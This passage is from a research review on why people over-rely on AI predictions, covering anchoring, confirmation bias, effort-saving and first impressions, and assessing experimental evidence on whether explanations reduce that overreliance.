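Rastogi and colleagues reasoned that if people stop adjusting too soon because adjusting takes effort, more time should help. They had 47 online participants predict whether students would pass a class, using ten facts such as absences and past failures. After 15 practice cases, the participants judged 36 more with an AI's answer on the screen. In eight of these, the researchers had reversed a correct AI answer. Each case stayed on the screen for 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds, and participants could not move on early. They rejected the reversed answers 48% of the time at 10 seconds and 67% at 25 seconds.

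This fits anchoring, but the evidence is weak. The confidence interval for the trend nearly included zero. The study also had no group without the AI, and ten seconds may be too short to weigh ten facts with or without a prediction on the screen. Extra time also makes checking easier, so the same result would be expected if people were trying to save effort.

The researchers' second experiment, with 479 participants, did include people who worked alone. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, people given 25 seconds were right 61.8% of the time without the AI's answer and 37.5% of the time with it. The wrong answers clearly swayed people towards them, and 25 seconds was not enough to undo this. A further group, which also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high, was right in 43.8% of these cases, still far below people working alone.

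It is less clear that anchoring led participants to follow the AI. The researchers had told everyone that the AI was 85% accurate, which was true in the practice cases, but it was right in only 60% of the test cases. People working alone were right about 62% of the time. Someone who is right that often and believes the AI is right 85% of the time has a good reason to follow it. The participants' mistake may have been to believe an accuracy figure that was wrong for the test cases.

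*Stuck on Suggestions*, the study of pathology experts, tried to measure automation bias and anchoring separately. For automation bias, it counted the cases in which a wrong AI estimate turned a correct assessment into a wrong one, and found 38. An assessment was correct if it fell on the right side of a 25% threshold that matters for genetic testing. For anchoring, it calculated how strongly the final estimates depended on the expert's first estimate (a weight of 0.55) and on the AI's (0.44).

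These two measures can describe the same behaviour. Suppose the true figure is 15%, the expert first estimates 20%, the AI predicts 40%, and the expert settles on 30%. The expert has moved halfway to the AI's number and crossed the threshold, so this counts as automation bias. If the AI had predicted 28%, the same halfway move would have led to 24%, which would not count, even though the expert's thinking could have been identical. The study treats anchoring as one facet of automation bias and uses a single measure of reliance to represent both when examining the effects of experience and confidence.

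A weight of 0.44 isn't obviously too high, either. If two estimates are independent and about equally good, it is sensible to average them, which gives each a weight of 0.5. People usually give advice a weight of around 0.3. The experts' average error also fell when they had the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points on the images without a time limit. The experts moved less towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, but they still moved towards it, and they had no sure way of knowing when it was worse.

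Some of the 0.44 is also a statistical effect that would have appeared even if the experts had ignored the AI. People who judge the same image twice rarely give the same answer, even without advice. About half of the AI's predictions were highly accurate, so a second estimate that happened to land nearer the truth would often land nearer the AI's number too. A second unaided round would have shown how large this effect was.

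A better test of anchoring uses a number that people know is uninformative. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) had legal professionals roll loaded dice before proposing a sentence in a criminal case, and those who rolled a high number proposed longer sentences. The equivalent test in the plant would show operators a number they knew was random. If it moved their estimates as much as the model's prediction did, that would be strong evidence of anchoring. Neither the student-performance experiments nor the pathology study included such a condition, so they show only that people move towards an AI's answer, which every account in the table predicts.

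### Looking for what fits

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember information that fits what a person already believes. A prediction can supply that belief. For example, an operator who reads "failure likely" might check the vibration trend, see a small bump at 3 a.m. and take it as a sign of wear, when without the prediction they would have dismissed it as noise.

More time and further checking should help an operator who is anchored on the prediction or saving effort, but further checking may worsen confirmation bias, because the operator keeps collecting evidence that supports the alarm. The most direct test is therefore to let people gather evidence that contradicts the AI and see whether they learn from it.

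*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports this kind of test with physicians. In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

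The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" label. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. Their ratings averaged 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group.

The physicians' choices helped make the labels look right. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 "low" patients, only because more of the "high" patients got the drug. To discover the error, a physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group, or only the untreated ones. The average physician left just three "high" patients untreated, too few to learn much from.

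In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and this time 70% of both groups recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" patients, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct rating was 0 for both. At those rates of treatment, a physician would have seen about 16 "high" patients take the drug and recover, compared with about 8 "low" patients. People who judge a treatment by how often they see it followed by recovery will overrate whatever they use most. Physicians who treated more of the "low" patients tended to rate the drug as more effective for that group, although this correlation doesn't prove that one caused the other.

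Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and they were trained to follow classification systems unless they had a strong reason not to. This explains their treatment decisions better than it explains their ratings. By the end of the experiment, they had seen 60 outcomes, and a rating of 67.6 for a useless drug reflected those outcomes poorly.

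The experiments show that people can keep believing a wrong label even as evidence against it accumulates. They don't show whether physicians misread the evidence or collected an unbalanced sample of it. To find out, researchers could show a second group the same balanced set of treated and untreated patients, with no choice about whom to treat. If that group's ratings were equal, the problem would lie in how people gather evidence, and better record-keeping could fix much of it.

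The pump operator has a similar problem if they shut the pump down at every alarm. Unless someone then opens the pump and inspects the bearing, the operator never finds out which alarms were false, and whenever nothing breaks after a shutdown, the model seems to have helped prevent a failure.

### Believing that machines are objective

The media researcher S. Shyam Sundar coined the term "machine heuristic" for the belief that machines are accurate, impartial and free of human failings. This belief is a shortcut because it lets an operator judge the source instead of the answer. The operator thinks "the computer worked it out" and doesn't check further. Deference to authority is closely related but depends on status. An operator may obey the panel because it is the plant's official system, whatever they think of computers in general.

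Unlike the other causes, this belief implies that people would rely more on advice labeled as coming from a machine than on identical advice labeled as coming from a person. Participants did so in the cooperation game that Klingbeil and others ran.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, expected to find automation bias but did not. In three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with civil servants, people were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. This is evidence against the idea that people defer to machines in particular, though participants may have relied too much on both sources equally.

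The physician experiments also suggest that a belief in machines does not drive the effect. Vinas and her colleagues had already run the task with members of the public in 2025 without describing the classification as AI-based, and those participants also followed wrong labels and failed to learn from the outcomes. In the first physician experiment, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable or had a more positive attitude to AI did not show a larger gap between the patients they treated in the two groups. Vinas and colleagues point out that people's stated opinions may differ from the assumptions they act on. Still, if a belief in machines were driving the effect, one would expect at least some relationship between those opinions and the gap.

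Some weaker evidence points the other way. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites an experiment by Logg and others (2019) in which people gave algorithmic advice an average weight of about 0.45, compared with the 0.3 typical for advice. The two figures come from different studies and tasks, so other differences between them could explain the gap. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments, describes an experiment in which people with and without AI expertise both put unwarranted faith in numbers. That may be a belief about numbers more than about machines, but either way it would lead operators to put more trust in a panel that shows "0.83".

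A machine label sometimes makes people defer more to advice and sometimes doesn't, probably depending on which human adviser the machine is compared with. A stranger's advice about whom to trust in a game is easy to ignore, but a human expert in a government office already has authority, so labelling the advice as an algorithm's adds little deference. How researchers describe the system also matters, as Horowitz and Kahn found with their aircraft-identification aid.

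### Saving effort and attention

Checking a prediction takes mental effort, which people tend to avoid when they can. Psychologists call this the "cognitive miser" hypothesis. On this account, the operator may accept the pump model's answer without any special faith in the model, because the answer seems plausible, is usually right, and would take work to check.

Skipping a check can be sensible. Looking at the vibration trend takes ten seconds and may save a day's production, but sending a technician out takes forty minutes, during which a failing pump could seize. An operator who always looks at the screen but rarely sends the technician may be using their time well. Saving effort becomes a bias when people skip checks whose likely benefit outweighs the time and risk involved.

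Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), explains both complacency and automation bias largely through attention. Complacency arises when an operator's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. The operator shifts attention to the work that only they can do, which is a reasonable response to a reliable system. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, and an operator who isn't looking won't notice small failures, so it seems safe to look even less. On this account, overreliance can build up over months without the operator ever deciding to trust the machine.

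Operators can be prone to automation bias even when they are doing only one task. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reports that the 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera tied the bias more closely to mental load than to doing several tasks at once. The harder it was to verify that the automation was working correctly, the more likely people were to trust it wrongly. If so, moving the plant's vibration trend from another building to the neighbouring screen should reduce overreliance, even if the model, its accuracy and the operator's opinion of it stay the same. Anchoring and a belief in machines give no particular reason to expect this reduction unless effort is also involved.

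The evidence for this cause is good because researchers have directly observed people skipping checks, as in the prescribing experiment with medical students. Skitka also concluded that people follow wrong output because they fail to look. Romeo and Conti, who reviewed 35 studies, conclude that people become less complacent about wrong AI recommendations when they put more effort into checking them.

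In the pathology study, too, experts who had only ten seconds per image gave the AI's estimate more weight (0.48, up from 0.41) and their own less (0.50, down from 0.57). They abandoned a correct judgement in 19 cases in each condition, but under time pressure their answers in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19. With so few cases, this difference could easily be due to chance.

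Effort cannot explain everything, however. The pathology experts had no other screen to open or test to order, because all the evidence was in the image they were already examining. Accepting the AI's number may have saved them some mental work, but then "saving effort" and "adjusting too little" are nearly the same explanation. Rastogi and colleagues make this link when they describe anchoring as a trade-off between time and accuracy, in which people stop adjusting when they expect the added accuracy not to justify the extra time.

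### First impressions, and giving up on a system

An operator's early experience with the pump model may influence their opinion of it more than it should. The operator would then be anchoring on a general opinion of the system instead of a number for a single case. If so, two operators who see the same predictions in a different order should end up with different opinions.

In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) tested this with an image classifier that supposedly identified insects and other arthropods. It was right about 19 of 40 images. Some participants saw all the correct answers first, and the rest saw the wrong ones first. Of the 111 people in the analysis, about half had studied entomology for at least a year and the others knew little about it.

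The order of correct and wrong answers made a large difference to trust among the people who knew about insects. Those who saw the errors first initially trusted the system little, and their trust barely recovered as its answers improved. Only 8 of these 27 people said their trust had risen, and 11 said they distrusted the system throughout. One noticed that it had become much more accurate but thought the early mistakes were too serious to forgive. Those who saw correct answers first began with high trust, which fell as the errors appeared.

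Some of that difference is reasonable, because participants rated their trust every five images, and halfway through, one group had seen 19 correct answers out of 20 while the other had seen none. The final estimates of the system's accuracy are a better test, because by then everyone had seen the same 40 images. Knowledgeable participants who had seen the correct answers first still gave significantly higher estimates, so the order had distorted their judgement.

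The order made no significant difference to novices, who trusted the system and overestimated its accuracy in both conditions. Nourani and colleagues suggest that novices couldn't recognise the errors. For example, someone who doesn't know what a metalmark butterfly looks like has no reason to lose trust in the system when it mislabels one.

This experiment measured trust, which is an attitude, so it can't show that first impressions change what people do. According to *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a later experiment by Nourani and others did find that people who saw a system's strengths early made significantly more errors by relying on it. Those who saw its weaknesses early made fewer errors but underestimated the system.

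The radiologists in the mammogram study and the participants in Rastogi and colleagues' experiments all got a good first impression of the AI, so they may have followed its later mistakes more readily than people would with a system that failed in its first week.

A bad first impression can lead people to reject a system that would help them. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments on algorithm aversion, participants who had seen the algorithm err were less willing to tie their pay to its forecasts rather than a person's.

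Professionals can ignore a good system too. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a trial at the emergency dispatch centre in Copenhagen. A model listened to calls and alerted the dispatcher when it detected a likely cardiac arrest. In tests it had recognised more arrests than the dispatchers, and faster. Yet dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than those without them, apparently because they tended to disregard the alerts. Nobody studied why, but Hildt suggests poor training, a lack of trust in a tool that gave no explanation, and its many false alerts. Each false alert could have sent an ambulance to someone who did not need it, so the dispatchers had a strong incentive to be sceptical.

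These results seem to contradict the physician experiments, in which people kept believing the AI after seeing many outcomes. The difference may be how visible the errors were. An entomologist can see that a label is wrong, and a forecast that misses by a wide margin is obviously bad. The wrong patient labels were harder to detect because a "highly sensitive" patient who failed to recover could just have been unlucky, and only a comparison across dozens of patients would have revealed the problem. If this is right, people will tend to be too harsh on systems whose mistakes are conspicuous and too lenient with those whose mistakes show up only in the statistics. Operators could lose trust in a pump model that triggers one absurd alarm but go on for years trusting one that slightly overstates every risk.

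### Following advice that one already agrees with

In their second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found a different bias from the one they were looking for. People were more likely to follow a prediction when it matched stereotypes about the group the person in question belonged to, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers call this selective adherence.

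Selective adherence is confirmation bias that starts from the person's own view instead of the system's. It corresponds to a γ above 1 in Rastogi and colleagues' formula, which means the earlier belief counts for too much. In the pump example, an operator who has always considered this make of pump unreliable would accept its alarms without checking and question alarms from a make they like. Their overall rate of following the model might look normal, so to detect the problem, the plant would have to record operators' beliefs before they see the predictions, then compare how they treat predictions that agree with those beliefs and predictions that don't.

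The pathology experts seldom switched sides of the threshold when the AI contradicted their first assessment, and *Stuck on Suggestions* concludes that they were reluctant to accept such advice whether it was right or wrong. This reluctance protected them from some of the AI's errors but also left some of their own uncorrected. Romeo and Conti report more generally that people who are confident in their own judgement and know little about how an AI works may rely too much on a model that agrees with them and too little on one that could correct them.

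The evidence for selective adherence is also inconsistent. The civil servants in the third Dutch experiment did not show it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran that experiment shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. It's also possible that the effect is weaker among professionals or was never very robust.

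### Letting the system take the blame

An operator who doubts an alarm may still follow it because that is easier to defend than ignoring it. Unlike the other shortcuts, this one changes what operators do without changing what they believe about the pump, so we should expect a gap between their beliefs and their actions. For example, an operator might estimate a 10% chance of failure when asked in confidence but shut the pump down anyway, even though they would have kept it running at the same risk if no alarm had been logged.

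There is little direct evidence. The survey of Canadian judges and lawyers recorded what people said about their motives, but it does not show how much the risk-scoring software changed their decisions. In the experiment reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students in a flight simulator that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer automation errors than the others.

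Responsibility therefore affects reliance, but the experiment doesn't establish that people were using the aid as an excuse. Students who expect to defend their accuracy have a reason to check the gauges more carefully, so a tendency to save effort would explain the result equally well. A proper test would ask operators for a private estimate of the risk before they act, and vary whether managers blame them more for ignored alarms or for unnecessary shutdowns. If the shutdowns changed while the estimates stayed the same, blame would be the cause of the change.

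### Causes and labels

No single shortcut can explain all the errors in these experiments. An operator who misses six hours of rising vibration while the panel stays dark has stopped looking, with no alarming number to anchor on and no advice to follow. Attention and effort explain this kind of error best, and this explanation also has the best evidence, because researchers have seen people check less. But the pathologists were looking at the evidence when they gave up correct judgements, so something must also affect how people weigh a prediction against evidence they can see.

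It is unclear what that something is. "Anchoring" accurately describes the movement towards the AI's answer, but in the experiments with AI the term mostly names that movement without explaining it. The same movement could come from a false belief about the system's accuracy or from sensible averaging. The belief that machines are objective is a real alternative explanation because researchers can test it by changing the name of the source, but the results of those tests conflict. The evidence for first impressions is stronger because Nourani and colleagues changed only the order of the images, although it concerns trust more than decisions. The physician experiments provide good evidence that a wrong label can affect what information people collect, but they don't show that this is the main reason people go on believing the label.

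These causes can also reinforce one another. After a good first month, the operator trusts the pump model more and sees less reason to check it, but an operator who doesn't check won't see the errors that would lower that trust. The shutdown may then have been caused by more than one shortcut. Interrupting the cycle at any point could help, but making checks easier is probably the simplest option for a plant, since it can move a vibration trend to a nearer screen without having to change anyone's beliefs.

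## Is a prediction accepted more readily when it comes without an explanation?

A common view of automation bias is that people follow a machine uncritically because they cannot see its reasons. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) note in *Unveiling the hidden layer* that earlier research has mostly linked the bias to opaque or highly automated systems. If opacity is the cause, a plant could reduce overreliance by printing the model's reasons under the red panel.

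Many experiments show people following unexplained predictions, but this doesn't prove that the missing explanation made them do it. They might have followed explained predictions just as often. The claim combines three comparisons, which would look like this in the plant:

| Comparison | What operators see | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A prediction or none | Half see the red panel and the gauges, half see only the gauges | The panel moves operators towards its answer |
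| An unexplained or an explained prediction | Half see "0.83", half see "0.83" and a feature attribution | Operators who see only the number follow it more often |
| The same two displays when the prediction is wrong | As above, but the pump is healthy | Operators who see only the number shut down more healthy pumps |

A study can show the effect of leaving out the explanation by comparing a panel that gives only the prediction with one that also explains it. Comparing the prediction-only panel with no panel can't show this, because nobody in that comparison sees an explanation. Following more alarms isn't a fault if the extra ones are correct, so a plant worried about overreliance needs to know what operators do when the prediction is wrong.

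### Why an explanation could work either way

Operators may accept a prediction more readily without an explanation because a score of "0.83" alone gives them no reasoning to object to. If the panel gave "sensor type B" as the main reason, the operator could object immediately. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) suggests that missing explanations may be why decision aids sometimes make people's decisions worse.

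Matschak and colleagues add two ways in which showing the reasons for a prediction could make people more careful. Reading the reasons takes time, which interrupts quick acceptance, and the reasons may conflict with the person's own reasoning. For example, an operator who has looked only at vibration may see that the model relied on motor current, and go back to check the current.

The argument against the claim is that an explanation also gives people reasons to accept a prediction. "Rising bearing temperature" sounds like something an engineer would say, so a false alarm with that label may seem better supported than one that shows only a number. Matschak et al. expect explanations to make a system look more competent. They also expect users to see the system more as a colleague who shares responsibility for the decision, which gives users less reason to check the prediction.

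A missing explanation can also make people less willing to accept a prediction. One suggested reason the Copenhagen dispatchers ignored their cardiac-arrest alerts is that the tool gave no explanation. Alufaisan and colleagues expected people to follow explained predictions more often than unexplained ones, the opposite of the common claim.

Both arguments could be right. The same explanation might make some operators suspicious and reassure others, and the average acceptance rate would then barely change even though many individual decisions did.

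### A prediction compared with none

There is good evidence that unexplained predictions influence decisions. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases that included chest X-rays and asked them to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. Unexplained predictions from an ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, while those from deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points.

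Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found a similar pattern among 94 radiographers and radiography students, although the gains were larger than the losses. Each participant judged X-rays of the arm or hand from three examinations. The AI was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. Participants first judged the images without the AI, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it most, and finally saw its diagnosis with a percentage confidence.

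| | Images alone | After the heatmap | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

Only the rise for correct predictions was statistically significant. The diagnosis seems to have influenced people more than the heatmap did, but it always came last, after participants had looked at the images several times. Everyone who saw the diagnosis had already seen the heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether the heatmap made the diagnosis more or less persuasive.

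AI predictions don't always make people more accurate. Alufaisan and colleagues asked each of 300 online participants to judge either whether someone had a high income, using census data, or whether a defendant would reoffend, using criminal records. The AI was right about 84% of the time on income and 69% on reoffending. Its predictions made people more accurate on income but not on reoffending, where people working alone were right 64% of the time.

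These results support a modest version of the claim, that an unexplained prediction can pull people towards its answer, even when that answer is wrong. An explained prediction can do the same. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without a group who saw unexplained predictions, they might have concluded that explanations improved people's decisions, when the predictions alone had done about as well. The common claim rests on the reverse mistake, since someone who studies only unexplained predictions may blame the missing explanation for an effect that any prediction would have had.

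### Unexplained and explained predictions compared

For each task, Alufaisan and colleagues randomly assigned 50 people to work alone, 50 to see the AI's prediction, and 50 to see the prediction with an explanation. The explanation was a short rule listing the facts that were enough to produce the prediction, so changing the other facts would not normally alter it. In the plant, such a rule might be "vibration above 7 mm per second and bearing above 85 degrees". Each participant judged 50 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

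People who saw explanations were not significantly more or less likely to give the AI's answer (p = 0.62). If explanations had no effect, a difference at least this large would still be expected 62% of the time, so the result gives no reason to think they had one, though it doesn't prove that they had none.

Agreement is usually a poor measure of reliance, but this matters less in a randomised comparison. The two groups should have had similar opinions on average before seeing the AI's predictions, so any systematic difference in agreement would have come from the explanations.

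When describing their strategies, 34 of the 100 participants who saw explanations said they had used the AI, either as their main guide or alongside the data, compared with 21 of the 100 who saw only predictions. Explanations may have made people more aware of the AI, or more willing to mention it, without changing how often they followed it. Alufaisan and colleagues treated this analysis as exploratory and could not classify a quarter of the responses in each group because they were blank or made no sense.

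*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller study in which 48 non-experts decided whether to grant parole to candidates whose profiles came from adapted criminal records. They agreed with the AI in 58.9% of cases without explanations and 56.6% with them. The direction of this difference contradicts the arguments for leaving explanations out, but the difference of 2.2 points was not significant (p = 0.305). A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published test runs from a fall of about 6.6 points with explanations to a rise of about 2.1, so the study can't rule out a modest effect.

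Agreement was low partly because of the study's design. The researchers made the AI's recommendation right half the time, so someone who ignored it would still have agreed with it in about half the cases. Participants seem to have moved towards the AI by only about nine percentage points when it gave no explanations and seven when it did.

Daish and colleagues' explanations also did not give the AI's reasons for its advice about a particular candidate. They were charts of how strongly the AI supposedly favoured one ethnic group over another and which inputs contributed to this bias. The equivalent in the plant would be a note on how often the model gives false alarms for different makes of pump.

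The researchers generated the charts with random numbers, half showing low bias and half showing high bias. A high-bias chart might have made people distrust the recommendation, while a low-bias one might have reassured them. The overall agreement figure combines responses to both kinds, so it is weak evidence about whether people follow a prediction less when they can see the reasons for it.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. This goes against the common claim that people accept a prediction more readily when it comes without an explanation. The experiments covered three datasets and used an AI about as accurate as the participants, so that people and the AI had a fair chance to correct each other. People did better with the AI than either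 did alone, but explanations did not increase the gain.

It isn't certain why Bansal and colleagues found this effect when Alufaisan and colleagues did not. One possible reason is that Alufaisan and colleagues told participants after every case whether they were right. Participants could then judge the AI by its record, so explanations may have had less influence. The two studies also used different tasks and kinds of explanation. Neither study found that people accept unexplained predictions more readily.

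### When the prediction is wrong

An explanation could be valuable even if it leaves the overall acceptance rate unchanged. Operators might follow more correct alarms and fewer false ones, and the two changes could cancel out. So the results for wrong predictions need separate attention.

Participants in Alufaisan and colleagues' study followed the AI less often when it was wrong, so they were somewhat able to detect its errors. They were better at this on the income task than on the reoffending task, but explanations did not significantly improve their ability on either.

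Jabbour and colleagues provide a harder test, because an explanation might have exposed their biased models' mistakes. One model, for example, treated old age as a sign of pneumonia. Half of the clinicians saw heatmaps marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. For the biased models, these heatmaps could highlight areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, much like the pump model that raises an alarm because of "sensor type B".

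The heatmaps helped little, if at all. Compared with no AI, biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The difference was not significant, and its confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The explanations may have prevented a fair part of the harm, but this experiment doesn't show that they did.

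In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for patients described in short written cases. Some cases came with a machine-learned recommendation and one of several kinds of explanation. The researchers judged the clinicians' choices against those of expert psychopharmacologists. The recommendations did not significantly improve the choices overall, and wrong recommendations with a brief, easily understood explanation made them significantly worse.

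The experiment shows that clinicians can follow bad advice even when it comes with an easily understood explanation. It doesn't prove that the explanation made them do worse, because they did worse than with no recommendation, not necessarily worse than they would have with the same wrong recommendation and no explanation. The difference between a significant drop with one kind of explanation and a non-significant drop with another may also be due to chance.

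Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, studied this question using Coloured Trails, a research game about decision-making, and a simulated radiology task. Explanations did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it, but they helped people finish faster and often made them more accurate. People who accept more of a system's mistakes can still be more accurate overall if they also accept more of its correct answers.

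#### Competing effects

Matschak and colleagues tried to measure how explanations could make people both more and less careful. They asked 200 online participants to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants answered, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. For 102 participants, the recommendation came with a feature attribution showing how much different facts about the car had contributed to it. The other 98 saw no explanation. The researchers altered some of the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time, and gave participants no feedback.

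After the task, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI had seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. The researchers then used a statistical model to relate these ratings to negative consultations, the cases in which someone gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. They found two opposing patterns:

- Among people who rated the AI's competence and responsibility the same, those who found it more transparent had fewer negative consultations (a coefficient of −0.26).
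- People who found the AI more transparent also tended to consider it more competent and more responsible. Both of those opinions went with more negative consultations (a combined coefficient of +0.43).

The second pattern was stronger, so people who found the AI more transparent had more negative consultations overall (+0.17). Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency can both encourage scrutiny and make people too willing to defer. They did not find these competing effects for positive consultations, in which the AI corrects a person's mistake.

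This is a plausible account of why studies of explanations disagree, but it doesn't show that the explanations caused the extra mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but they couldn't randomly assign how transparent the AI felt to participants. Some people may be inclined to think well of an AI, and so rate it as transparent and competent and follow it more often. Participants also gave their ratings after the task, so those who had followed the AI may have rated it more highly to justify what they had done.

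The direct effect of showing explanations was much less clear. The published correlation between seeing them and having negative consultations was only 0.105, which implies roughly 1.1 negative consultations per person with explanations and 0.85 without. That difference could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200. Explanations also accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how transparent participants rated the AI. If anything, participants who saw no explanation resisted wrong advice slightly better, contrary to the common claim.

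### What explanations add to accuracy

Combining experiments can reveal small effects that single experiments miss. Haag (2026) combined 33 studies from 27 papers in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (XAI stands for explainable AI). All the studies involved classification tasks, and Haag measured performance as the share of decisions people got right.

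Because the tasks differed in difficulty, he converted each result into a standardised mean difference. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread of individual scores within the groups. Suppose operators with explanations judge 71% of pumps correctly on average, and operators without them judge 70% correctly. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, the standardised mean difference is 1/10, or 0.1.

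Most of the benefit of explained predictions seems to come from the prediction itself. People given explained predictions did 0.52 standard deviations better than people working without AI, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people given unexplained predictions (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). Scores in Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. At that spread, giving explained predictions to people working alone would raise their accuracy by nearly six points, while adding an explanation to a prediction would raise it by only about one point.

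Even that one point may overstate the benefit. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the risk that weaknesses in its design or reporting distorted the result. Researchers commonly gave too little information about how they had assigned people to groups, or they excluded participants after the experiment had begun. In studies at high risk of bias, the benefit of explanations was 0.28. In those at low risk it was only 0.05, which was not significant (p = 0.38). An earlier review by Schemmer and others, covering nine papers, also found a small, non-significant benefit.

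Haag found no clear winner among the types of explanation:

| Type of explanation | Example for the pump | Effect compared with AI alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Vibration contributed 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Example-based | Three similar past cases | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | With vibration below 5 mm per second, there would be no alarm | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

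Only the result for feature attributions was significant on its own, but this doesn't show that they are the best choice. The intervals for the other two types are wide enough to include the same benefit, and the differences between the three types could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). Haag suggests that how well an explanation suits the task matters more than its type, although his data could not test this directly.

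The findings also varied between studies, and five unusual results accounted for much of that variation. Without them, the benefit was still only 0.10. An explanation might therefore noticeably help or harm in a particular setting, even though most of the studies found little difference.

The comparison is also flawed because some people in Haag's "AI alone" groups saw a confidence score with the prediction. The score indicates uncertainty, so those predictions were already partly explained. If confidence scores help people, including them would make the benefit of adding an explanation look smaller than it would in a comparison with bare predictions.

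### Why accuracy cannot settle the question

Haag measured how often people were right, not how often they accepted a prediction. When there are only two possible answers, the two are related like this:

share of right decisions = (share of predictions that are right × acceptance rate for those) + (share that are wrong × rejection rate for those)

Suppose the pump model makes 100 predictions, of which 80 are right. Two groups of operators, one with explanations and one without, might respond as follows:

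| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 64 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| All predictions accepted | 72 | 80 |
| Right decisions | 76 | 76 |

In this example, explanations increase the number of wrong predictions that operators follow by 50%, but accuracy is unchanged because operators also follow four more correct ones. A study that measured only accuracy would find that explanations made no difference.

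Operators' accuracy can rise even when they become less discriminating. If an AI made 80 right predictions and 20 wrong ones, and explanations raised the acceptance rate for both by 10 percentage points, operators would gain eight right decisions and lose two. Bansal and colleagues observe that earlier studies found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the people and the best human-AI team. In that situation, anything that persuades people to follow the AI more often tends to improve their results, even if it doesn't help them recognise mistakes.

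The small average benefit that Haag found could therefore have several causes. Explanations may have helped people reject a few more wrong predictions, as the common claim implies, or persuaded them to accept more predictions from systems that were usually right. However, explanations are unlikely to have typically prevented a large share of overreliance without causing some other loss, since accuracy should then have improved more.

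### Which comparison supports the claim

Only the comparison between a prediction and no prediction supports the common claim that people accept predictions more readily without an explanation. That comparison shows only that an unexplained prediction can change what people decide, and it gives no reason to think the missing explanation is the cause.

Studies comparing predictions with and without explanations do not support the claim that people accept unexplained predictions more readily. Alufaisan et al. and Daish et al. found no significant difference in agreement, while Bansal et al. found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations. Bansal et al.'s result deserves more weight than Daish et al.'s because it came from explanations of the AI's recommendations rather than charts of its general bias.

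When the prediction is wrong, there is again no good evidence that people follow it more readily without an explanation. Bansal and colleagues found that people followed wrong predictions more often when an explanation was given, as did Vered and colleagues in some conditions. But the evidence is too weak to establish that explanations generally increase overreliance. Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest slightly less overreliance with explanations, and several of the apparent harms could be due to chance or to comparisons with people who had no AI.

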